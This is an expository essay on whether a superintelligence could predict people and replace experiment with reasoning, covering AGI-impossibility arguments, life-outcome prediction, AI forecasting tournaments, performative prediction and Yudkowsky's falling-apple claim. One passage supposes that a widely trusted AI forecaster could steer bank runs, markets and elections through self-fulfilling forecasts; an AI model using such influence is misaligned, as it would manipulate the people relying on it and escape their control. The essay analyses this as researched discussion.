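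1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of people.
2. The only way to engineer this is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. Such software requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith therefore conclude that AGI is impossible, and that a Singularity is impossible too because it would require AGI. They mean mathematically impossible, like an algorithm that solves the halting problem, so faster computers would not help. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and claim that engineers will never build a machine with the general intelligence of even a crow.

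They give several properties of complex systems that they think defeat modelling:

- Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means that averages over space and time leave out important information.
- They are non-Markovian, which means that their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two.
- Several physical forces act in them at once, and nobody can model the combined effect exactly.
- A constant flow of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium.
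- They can gain new kinds of parts and interactions.
- Their behaviour depends on context, so no sample of past conversations, for example, represents all future ones.
- Small errors in a model of them grow exponentially.

These properties make modelling harder, but none makes it impossible. Longo and colleagues, who oppose reducing biology to physics, point out that physicists successfully model crystals and glasses even though these are non-ergodic. A modeller can often handle dependence on the past by including the relevant history in the present state. Chess programs, for instance, store whether the king has moved, because a player whose king has moved may not castle.

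Landgrebe and Smith describe turbulence as one of the simplest complex systems and say that nobody can compute its flows. But in 1972 Steven Orszag and G. S. Patterson simulated a small turbulent flow directly from the equations of fluid motion, using a grid of about 33,000 points. Simulating a flow ten times faster takes roughly a thousand times as much computation, and chaos prevents such simulations from predicting the exact path of every swirl for long. The computing demands and the chaos are real obstacles, but they don't prove that no algorithm exists.

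Landgrebe and Smith also assume that complex systems obey the laws of physics. If those laws are computable, then some program could simulate a brain, even if nobody could ever write it or have the resources to run it. To show that simulating a brain is mathematically impossible, they would have to show that the relevant laws are uncomputable, which they do not try to do.

Landgrebe and Smith revised and expanded *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* for its second edition (2025), which also draws evidence from anthropology. The core argument is the same, and the two main premises are stated in almost the same words, so objections to them apply to both editions.

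### Perfect models and useful ones

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and emeritus professor at Smith's university, raises several of these objections in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes between having no known method for modelling complex systems and proving that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith show that known methods fall short, but they offer no proof like Turing's for the halting problem. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities for the view that no breakthrough will come. Rapaport also notes that the complex systems textbook they rely on describes such systems as algorithmic.

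He then asks why an AGI would need a perfect model. People drive cars, hold conversations and run hospitals with incomplete knowledge, and they make mistakes. Every model leaves things out, and a model that included everything could be too complicated to use. If "predict" means to predict in full detail, this objection succeeds against the third premise, which requires a model good enough to predict the brain's behaviour. A rougher model might still reproduce the abilities that matter.

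Rapaport sometimes misstates the argument. When Landgrebe and Smith write that errors grow exponentially, he takes them to mean that the calculations belong to NP, a class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. They are describing how chaos makes a model drift from reality, not how long a calculation takes. The mistake barely weakens his case, because chaos prevents an exact forecast of what someone will say next week but doesn't prevent a machine from being intelligent.

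The second premise, that engineers would have to emulate the brain, is the most vulnerable. Rapaport compares it to believing that people could reach the Moon only by ladder, which overlooks rockets. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without copying how he thought, and today's language models can write programs, translate and answer questions on thousands of subjects without a model of anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that such systems are still less general than people, and examples of particular skills can't refute that. But to show that no other route exists, as they claimed, they would need an argument covering every possible design. Their case is stronger against Kurzweil's plan to copy individual brains than against AI in general.

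Their predictions about language have also fared badly. They argued that nobody could collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Chatbots now hold long conversations with hundreds of millions of people on almost any subject. Chatbots still make mistakes, some serious, but as Rapaport points out, people also miss puns and respond badly in emergencies.

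Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing on reliability. They argue that nobody can prove mathematically that a self-driving car will behave safely in every situation. Rapaport answers that the car only has to be safer than a human driver. That is a reasonable standard for cars, because engineers can count accidents and fix the faults, but it is harder to apply to a system whose first serious failure might be impossible to undo.

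## How well people and societies can be predicted

People are among the complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith thought nobody could model. Researchers have measured how predictable people are by trying to forecast children's school grades, survey answers and news events, and the results have varied widely.

### A contest to predict children's lives

In 2017 a group of sociologists challenged other researchers to predict how 4,242 American families had fared. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the contest, called the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a study that had followed the families since each had a child in a large city around 2000. By the time the children were nine, interviewers had questioned them, their parents and their teachers, tested their vocabulary and visited their homes. The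 contestants received 12,942 variables about each family.

Contestants had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's grade point average (GPA) and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted the rest. They could use any method, and many of the 160 teams with valid entries relied on machine learning.

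The organisers scored the entries with a measure called R², which compares a set of predictions with the simple strategy of guessing the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors of guessing the average).

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and guessing the average every time gives an R² of 0. The best entries scored roughly 0.2 on GPA and material hardship, but only about 0.05 on each of the remaining outcomes. Even with an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than from guessing the average, since √0.8 is about 0.89.

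The organisers also tried a standard statistical model with just four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome or a close proxy measured at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this baseline, and many others were worse. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth, and all the teams tended to go wrong on the same families. This suggests that the data limited them more than their choice of method did.

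A model with a low R² can still be useful when the outcome is rare. As *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out, only 6 per cent of the families in the training data had been evicted, while in 21 per cent the carer had lost a job, so the R² scores for the two outcomes are hard to compare. Suppose a model correctly identifies a tenth of families as having a 22 per cent risk of eviction, and the rest as having a risk of about 4 per cent. Its R² would be only about 0.05. A charity could use it to decide where to offer help, but most of the families it picked out would not be evicted.

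### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the winning algorithm had predicted. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

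E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²].

Here *Y* is a child's actual grade average, *X* is all the data about that child, and *f*(*X*) is the prediction. The first term on the right is "irreducible error", which arises because children with identical data still get different grades. The second is "learning error", which arises when the model's prediction differs from the average result for children with the same data.

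Learning error comes from having too few cases. Even if each of the 12,942 variables could take only two values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, and the contestants had grades for just 2,121 children. Reducing the list to 1,000 variables and considering their effects only singly and in pairs would still leave 500,500 numbers to estimate. Even a superintelligence could not solve this problem by collecting data on everyone alive, because with only about 33 yes-or-no variables there are already as many combinations as the world's eight billion people. Like any learner, it would have to assume that similar people tend to have similar outcomes.

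Some of the irreducible error came from causes nobody had recorded. A girl called Lola did much better than predicted, with an average of 3.75 instead of 3.04. Her mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, and the survey had no question about neighbours like that. Another girl, Hennessey, had told the interviewers that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the most negative answer available, and it did not capture the physical fights and calls to the police in their relationship.

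Other causes came later. Bella's father died after the last data were collected, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average for that term was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, and it recovered once his mother made him work upstairs.

The error is irreducible only for a forecaster who has the same data. Someone with access to the families' messages might have known about Lola's neighbour, and a doctor might have expected the death of Bella's father. The interviews cannot distinguish chance from unobserved causes. The Challenge shows how little a very good survey can reveal about a child six years later, but it doesn't set a limit on what forecasters with other data could predict. Adding variables would reduce the irreducible error, but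 Lundberg and colleagues warn that doing so could increase the learning error unless the survey also covered more people.

Lifespan is even harder to predict from social data. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* tested several algorithms, and the best achieved an R² of 0.013 using people's basic social and demographic characteristics. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years, so it could barely distinguish people who died young from people who died old.

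Totals are much easier to predict than individual cases. If 4,000 families each have an independent 6 per cent risk of eviction, the expected total is 240 evictions, and the actual number will usually be within about 15 of that. Insurers depend on this predictability. It weakens when the risks are linked, as when a recession puts many people out of work at once.

### Simulated people

Language models have given researchers another way to predict individuals. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans on their lives and opinions for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. Both the participants and their simulated counterparts, or "agents", answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour.

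The agents matched about 69 per cent of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only about 81 per cent of their own answers. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and reported a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent. Agents that knew only a person's age, sex, race and political views reached about 71 per cent on the same scale, so much of the accuracy came from knowing what similar people tend to say. In games where people divided or invested real money, the interviews gave the agents no clear advantage over this basic information.

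A larger set of tests was less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of Americans who had each answered about 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with the real people's in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation was only about 0.2. The two results are compatible because an agent can match many answers by giving the most common one, but it gets a high correlation only if it captures how people differ from one another.

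Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. They made it by training Meta's language model Llama further on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models did in almost every experiment, and it still predicted people's choices when the researchers changed the story around a task.

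Critics doubted that Centaur reproduces how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose option A, Centaur often kept giving the answers that were correct under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the experiments that let it predict choices without understanding the task. This matters little to a researcher forecasting the result of a familiar kind of experiment, but it makes Centaur unreliable in new situations.

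All three systems predict what people answer or choose when a researcher gives them a fixed set of options. None of these tests measured whether a simulation could predict if Bella would drop out of school or when a particular couple would divorce. To predict that, a simulation would also need to include the other people in a person's life and the chance events that affect it.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

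In forecasting tournaments, entrants estimate the probability of public events, such as a company going public by March. The people with the best records are called superforecasters. A 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that they could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

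In February 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake its community by April and its professional forecasters (Pros) by mid-2027. Its tournaments compare a team of Pros with a team of the best AI systems (bots). To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability they gave the actual result by the probability the Pros gave it, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. A negative score means the Pros did better.

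| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

On this scale, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual result a probability about 18 per cent lower than the Pros did, while a score of −1.25 means about 1 per cent lower. The latest comparison used 99 questions, too few to show which team was better. But Metaculus reports that nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot.

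The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which Epoch AI describes as combining questions from prediction markets with questions generated from databases. It grades forecasts with a version of the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70 per cent for an event that happens scores 0.09. In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, the best language model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. By then, the typical member of the public had dropped to 22nd place on the leaderboard, behind many AI models.

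By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the Institute had to estimate statistically how the same people would have done on newer questions.

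Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its point about the old baseline is sound. The company also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they receive, because an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked this more widely in August. Of the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the market price they had received, and none was demonstrably better. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't clearly beat the price either, so these results weaken both sides' claims.

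On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours building it. One season earlier, Metaculus's own bot had come 33rd. The result is impressive, but the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. It attributes much of the bots' success to the amount of research they can do. Preseen's system, for example, read the official results in Amharic for a question about an election in Ethiopia.

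These tournaments mostly test whether a forecaster can predict what will happen, but a planner needs to know what will happen *if* it acts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still think these systems are behind superforecasters.

Nobody knows how much better forecasts can get. A 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent on sports results and 6 per cent on cinema takings, which might mean that little more is predictable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues try to keep their matches uncertain. It also calculates that the market's small gain on sport was half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing. The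 post gives a 70 per cent chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Suppose a trusted forecaster announces that *x* per cent of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money this week. If *x* is at most 20, only the 5 per cent who need cash withdraw it. If *x* is 50 or more, panic raises withdrawals to 95 per cent. In between, each extra point in the forecast causes three more points of withdrawals, so the actual percentage is 5 + 3(*x* − 20).

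Three forecasts would come true: 5, 27.5 and 95 per cent. The middle one is unstable. If the forecaster announces 28, then 29 per cent of depositors plan to withdraw. Correcting the forecast to 29 raises that to 32, and further corrections take it to 41, 68 and finally 95. Starting from 27, corrections lead down through 26, 23 and 14 to 5. The bank is equally sound either way, but a difference of one point in the forecast decides whether it survives. Real runs can be just as sudden. In March 2023, customers withdrew 42 billion dollars from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day.

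In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Simon considered election polls. Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point for every point above 50 in a published forecast, because some supporters stay at home. If the published forecast is 52, the candidate gets 51, but if it is 51⅓, the candidate gets exactly 51⅓.

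To prove this in general, let *f*(*x*) be the actual percentage after a forecast of *x*, and suppose that *f* is continuous, with no sudden jumps. At *x* = 0 the actual figure can't be lower than the forecast, and at *x* = 100 it can't be higher, so the two must be equal for some *x* from 0 to 100. Such an *x* is called a fixed point of *f*.

The proof fails if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people react. Suppose everyone in a town goes to a bar if the forecast says at most 60 per cent of them will go, and everyone stays at home if the forecast is higher. Any single figure will then be wrong, as with the lamp wired to do the opposite of a computer's forecast. If people differ in how much crowding they will tolerate, attendance changes more gradually with the forecast and a correct forecast can exist, though finding it still requires knowing how people will react.

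Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt extended this idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A bank that predicts who will repay a loan, for instance, may change how people behave, which changes the data it later uses to retrain its model. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it has helped to produce gives the same model.

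They proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* measures how much the data shift when the model changes. *γ* and *β* describe the loss, the function that measures the model's errors. *γ* is the least the loss curve bends as the model changes, and *β* limits how fast its slope changes with the model or the data. For a forecast of one number, graded by squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition requires that changing the forecast by one point always change the average result by less than one point. The election example meets this condition because the result changes by half a point. The bank example doesn't, because between 20 and 50 the result changes by three points for each point the forecast changes. A stable forecast can exist even when the condition fails, as the bank example shows, but retraining may lead to different stable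 forecasts or to none.

A stable forecast may also do harm. If depositors believe a forecast that 95 per cent of them will withdraw their money, the forecast proves accurate and the bank is destroyed. A forecaster whom everyone trusted could predict either 5 or 95 per cent and be right, and so would control the outcome. A superintelligence that people relied on might gain similar control over markets and elections, but only while they believed its forecasts.

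### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the main problem in running an economy is that nobody has all the facts. Much of the important knowledge is about particular times and places, such as which lorry is half empty today or which supplier is about to miss a deadline. This knowledge is spread among millions of people, and much of it is out of date by the time it reaches a central office.

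Hayek thought prices solve much of this problem. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why the price rose. In effect, the price condenses many local facts into one number that people can act on.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in an essay published in 1967 that a computer could solve the equations of a whole economy in less than a second. This answers an objection about the amount of calculation, but Hayek's main objection was about the data. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig gave a better reply in 2025, arguing that AI can turn local knowledge that was once hard to write down into data and process far more of it in one place, which may make central decisions more efficient than before. Sensors and delivery apps already record where many lorries are, which Hayek's central office could only have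 learned from reports.

More data would not solve the whole problem. A supplier who is about to miss a deadline may have good reasons to hide it. Some knowledge also doesn't exist until people have to choose. If nobody has ever charged a certain price for bread, the baker and the customers may not know how many loaves would sell until someone tries it. Past data may also mislead a planner who changes the rules, because people change their behaviour when they face a new policy, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976.

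Hayek's argument is strongest against a planner that would replace prices altogether. A superintelligence that traded in markets could see the price of tin like anyone else, and so benefit from what miners and manufacturers know without collecting that knowledge.

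## How far reasoning can replace experiment

Scientists have to run experiments, just as a baker has to try a new price to find out how many loaves will sell at it. Singularitarians and their critics disagree about how much of this experimentation a superintelligence could replace with reasoning.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made his boldest claim on this subject in the 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In it, stars flicker in a pattern of about four million bits that turns out to be a picture from another universe. People on this Earth have an average IQ of 140, and they receive a new picture every ten years. Over several decades, they work out much of the other universe's physics. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling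 apple and seriously consider it, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis."

Showing acceleration takes at least three frames. At 30 frames a second, an apple falls about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. Dividing this difference by the square of the time between frames gives the apple's acceleration.

### Solomonoff induction

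Yudkowsky compares human scientists with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of learning that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and Hutter later built into AIXI. As in AIXI, every program is a hypothesis, and one of *ℓ* bits has the weight 2^(−*ℓ*). If programs A and B both assign probabilities to the data, the odds of A against B after seeing the data are

2^(*ℓ*(B) − *ℓ*(A)) × *P*(data | A) / *P*(data | B).

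The first factor gives more weight to shorter programs, and the second to programs that predicted the data better. A long program can overtake a short one only if it predicts enough of the data better.

One bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Yudkowsky therefore calculates in *Einstein's Arrogance* that singling out one hypothesis from a hundred million takes about 27 bits of evidence, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple* says Yudkowsky puts the complexity of the laws of physics at about 500 bits. Three webcam frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits, or about 44,000 times as many.

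This comparison makes the claim look easier than it is. Most of the 22 million bits record things like the colour of the apple, and much of the third frame repeats the second. Yudkowsky acknowledges that repeated or irrelevant bits carry no new information. In the formula, if theories A and B predict the same pixels, the second factor is 1, and no number of further frames will change the odds.

### What the frames can show

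titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, wrote the essay that drew the comment. titotal takes the claim to mean that a superintelligence would have good reason to believe these theories, and accepts that it could learn a great deal from very few pictures. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings disappear at one edge and new ones appear at the other, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. But the returns diminish quickly. Once the superintelligence has established that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

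Three frames of a falling apple cannot establish that its acceleration is steady, because a parabola fits any three heights at equal intervals. Even if the acceleration were known to be steady, it could have many explanations. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall, Newton's law requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. A rule that everything in view accelerates downwards at a constant rate is much shorter and predicts the same pixels, so Solomonoff induction would assign it a higher probability.

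A second apple would not help, because the attraction between the two would be too weak to see. Newton's law implies that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than this attraction does. titotal's figure for their acceleration is about ten times too low, but the corrected figure leads to the same conclusion. A viewer would see two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against a force between masses.

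General relativity would be even harder to infer from the three frames. The apple falls about two centimetres in them, and over that distance the Earth's pull grows by only seven parts in a billion. Einstein's and Newton's predictions for the fall differ by less than the width of an atom. Astronomers detected such differences in Mercury's orbit, whose long axis turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. During an eclipse, they also measured how far the Sun bends starlight, which is at most 1.75 arcseconds.

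titotal finally revealed that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity. The trick shows that a machine could not be sure its pictures came from a world with our physics. It doesn't show what a machine could learn from a real webcam, which is what Yudkowsky described.

### The best replies

Commenters on the essay raised a good objection about simplicity. Einstein's equation for gravity fits on one line if the reader already understands curved geometry, and it may seem complicated only because people learn flat geometry first. Newton's law is easier to calculate with, but Solomonoff induction measures simplicity by the length of a program and ignores its running time. titotal answered that general relativity was natural for Einstein because he already had special relativity, which rested on experiments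 with electricity and light. Even if the commenters are right, their argument only makes Einstein's theory as simple as Newton's, and the rule that things accelerate downwards is simpler than both.

Another commenter pointed out that the frames show more than motion. Apples and grass depend on chemistry, and chemistry depends on quantum mechanics. A machine that worked out which simple laws allow living things to exist might therefore prefer modern physics to Newton's. This is the best defence of Yudkowsky's claim, because it uses evidence that titotal mostly ignores. But the machine would have to work out that a candidate set of laws leads to apples, and no ordinary computer has enough memory for an exact calculation of even a few hundred quantum particles. It would need excellent approximations, and it would have no experiments to check them against.

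Another comment counts against Yudkowsky, because a program that explains the video has to produce pixels and so must describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics. A supporter of his claim guessed that this description might take a megabyte. Three frames take up only about 2.8 megabytes before compression, which may be too little data to justify such a long program, and one with cruder physics might be shorter overall.

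### Proposing a theory and having reason to believe it

Much of the dispute depends on what it means to "consider" a theory. Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory before the first frame arrives, so seeing the apple adds no new theories. No real machine could do the same, because there are about 10¹⁵⁰ programs of 500 bits, far more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd gives as the limit on what the universe could have performed so far.

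A real machine would have to find general relativity, and *Einstein's Arrogance* argues that finding a theory takes evidence too. Unless it is lucky, a hunch that picks the right theory from a hundred million needs about 27 bits of evidence, as a proof would. By this standard, three frames would have to contain evidence that points to general relativity in particular, and titotal's comparison of the theories suggests they don't. Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible if the machine invents the theory as mathematics. Bernhard Riemann developed the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, long before Einstein needed it, and a superintelligence exploring that geometry might write down Einstein's equation, though it would have no reason to rely on the equation as a hypothesis about the world.

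Yudkowsky also argues that Einstein probably had overwhelming evidence by the time he found the right equations, so he was justified in being certain before anyone tested them. Einstein's earlier work suggests more caution. In 1913, with much the same evidence, he and Marcel Grossmann published different equations, which accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century of unexplained precession in Mercury's orbit. He defended them for about two years before replacing them.

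Even in *That Alien Message*, thinking does not replace observation. After studying the first picture for ten years, the imaginary civilisation still has two leading theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to decide between them.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, adds that data can contain an answer that nobody has time to extract. Its example is the shortest route through a few hundred cities. A map determines the answer, but finding it by trying every route would take longer than the age of the universe. Cleverer methods can be much faster, and mathematicians have used them to find the shortest route through 85,900 points.

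The post also argues, more usefully, that a learner that jumps straight to the right answer must already have acquired relevant knowledge from somewhere. Any AI that has read a physics textbook would recognise gravity in the first frame, so the practical dispute is about facts that no textbook contains.

### "Thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, Kelly argues that intelligence alone can't solve problems. He quotes a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out protein folding in a few hours and emails laboratories to order custom proteins. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better ones. Kelly replies that no amount of reading and thinking would reveal how cells age, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, he argues, and even physicists a thousand times smarter than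 today's would need a collider to learn anything new about particles.

Computers now predict the shapes of most proteins without new experiments, so part of the scenario has held up better than Kelly expected. But they were trained on structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, which supports his point about data. Kelly also accepts that a superintelligence would speed up science. His argument rules out instant results but doesn't settle whether such a system would need two years or fifty to cure a disease.

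One of Kelly's readers suggested getting around the problem by experimenting on a detailed computer model instead. Kelly's essay already contains an answer, which is that someone has to test the model against the real system, and those tests can go only as fast as the real system does.

### Practising in a simulated world

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, and some Singularitarians expect AI to master other tasks in the same way. Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI objects that a game of chess inside a computer is a real game of chess, while driving in a simulator is a different and probably easier task than driving on a street.

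By 2021 Waymo's software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads. The simulated distance is about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime, but the simulator was realistic only because its designers used the real miles to find its errors. A general who wanted to simulate an invasion could not collect data from practice invasions. Nor could an AI deduce from first principles how many troops the other side has or how willing they are to fight. Rocket designers can simulate fuel sloshing in a tank once they know it can push a rocket off course, but a simulator leaves out faults that nobody has thought of.

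Lee also wrote that Waymo's software did not seem to have become superhuman at driving. That judgment now looks wrong. By Waymo's own count, its driverless cars had covered 127 million miles by September 2025, with about 90 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. Lee's main argument still holds, because the company gathered far more real data over those years, and simulation made those data more useful but did not replace them.

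### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), tries to estimate how much these obstacles matter. He runs the AI company Anthropic and expects enormous benefits from AI, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate its limits. He borrows an idea from economics and asks what the returns to extra intelligence are when other things are scarce. He lists five limiting factors:

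- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and machines take time to build.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic or too complex to predict far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and their willingness to take part in trials.
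- Physical laws set limits that nothing can break, such as the speed of light.

Amodei thinks intelligence can gradually work around many of the other limits, for example by inventing faster experiments. He suggests that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

Faster thinking alone could not produce that tenfold gain. Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking and six years of waiting for experiments. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take six years. To finish in one year, the researchers would also have to cut the waiting by more than 80 per cent. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on how far AI can reduce the number and length of experiments.

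### Fewer and faster experiments

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smarter mind could greatly reduce both the number of experiments it needs and the time they take. It would learn more from each experiment and look for versions that give quick results.

Reasoning about how to design an experiment can greatly reduce the time it takes. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 chemicals makes a cell culture glow, and each test takes a month. Testing one chemical at a time would take about 43 years on average. If the chemicals do not interfere with one another, an experimenter can put half of them into one culture and eliminate 512 by seeing whether it glows. Repeating this with the remaining chemicals identifies the right one in ten tests, or ten months. The experimenter can also number the chemicals in binary and prepare ten cultures together,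 one for each digit, adding to each culture every chemical that has a 1 in that position. After one month, the pattern of glowing cultures gives the chemical's number.

The planning cuts 43 years to a month, but it can't cut the month to a day, because that would require an earlier sign of success, and early signs can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. When researchers later tested two of the drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. A superintelligence might have been more suspicious of treating steadier heartbeats as a sign of success, but it would have needed data about deaths to be sure.

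### Designing a drug on a computer

Drug design shows how calculation and experiment divide the work. Many drugs act by attaching to a protein. Chemists describe how tightly a drug binds by *K*, the concentration at which half of the protein molecules have a drug molecule attached. A smaller *K* means tighter binding. It is related to the energy of binding, Δ*G*, by

Δ*G* = *RT* ln *K*,

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the temperature and *RT* is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature.

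The best physical simulations typically get differences in Δ*G* between similar molecules right to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole. Because Δ*G* is proportional to the logarithm of *K*, an error of that size changes *K* by a factor of e^(1/0.6), or about five. To predict *K* to within 10 per cent, a program would have to reduce the error to about 0.06 kilocalories per mole. Measurements by different laboratories disagree by nearly 1 kilocalorie per mole, so as programs improved, there would soon be no data good enough to test them.

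Such a program is still very useful for choosing what to make. Suppose chemists think of 1,000 variants of a drug, and the variants' true binding energies vary around the original's with a standard deviation of 1 kilocalorie per mole. About 85 of the variants will bind at least ten times as tightly as the original. If the chemists made ten at random, they could expect about one success. If a program with random errors of the same size ranked all 1,000 and they made its top ten, they could expect seven or eight successes. They would still have to test the ten to find out which ones worked.

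Tight binding is also only one requirement for a drug. Chemists have to be able to make the molecule, and it has to dissolve, reach the right tissue, survive the liver and avoid attaching to other proteins that the patient needs. Above all, blocking the chosen protein has to help people with the disease. Calculating binding energy can't establish that, because it depends on how the whole body works.

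### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Mathematicians can test ideas without experiments on cells or patients. If a proof is written in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, often within minutes. An AI can therefore make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. In May 2025 DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose programs and automatically scores the results. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Anyone can confirm the result by working through the algebra.

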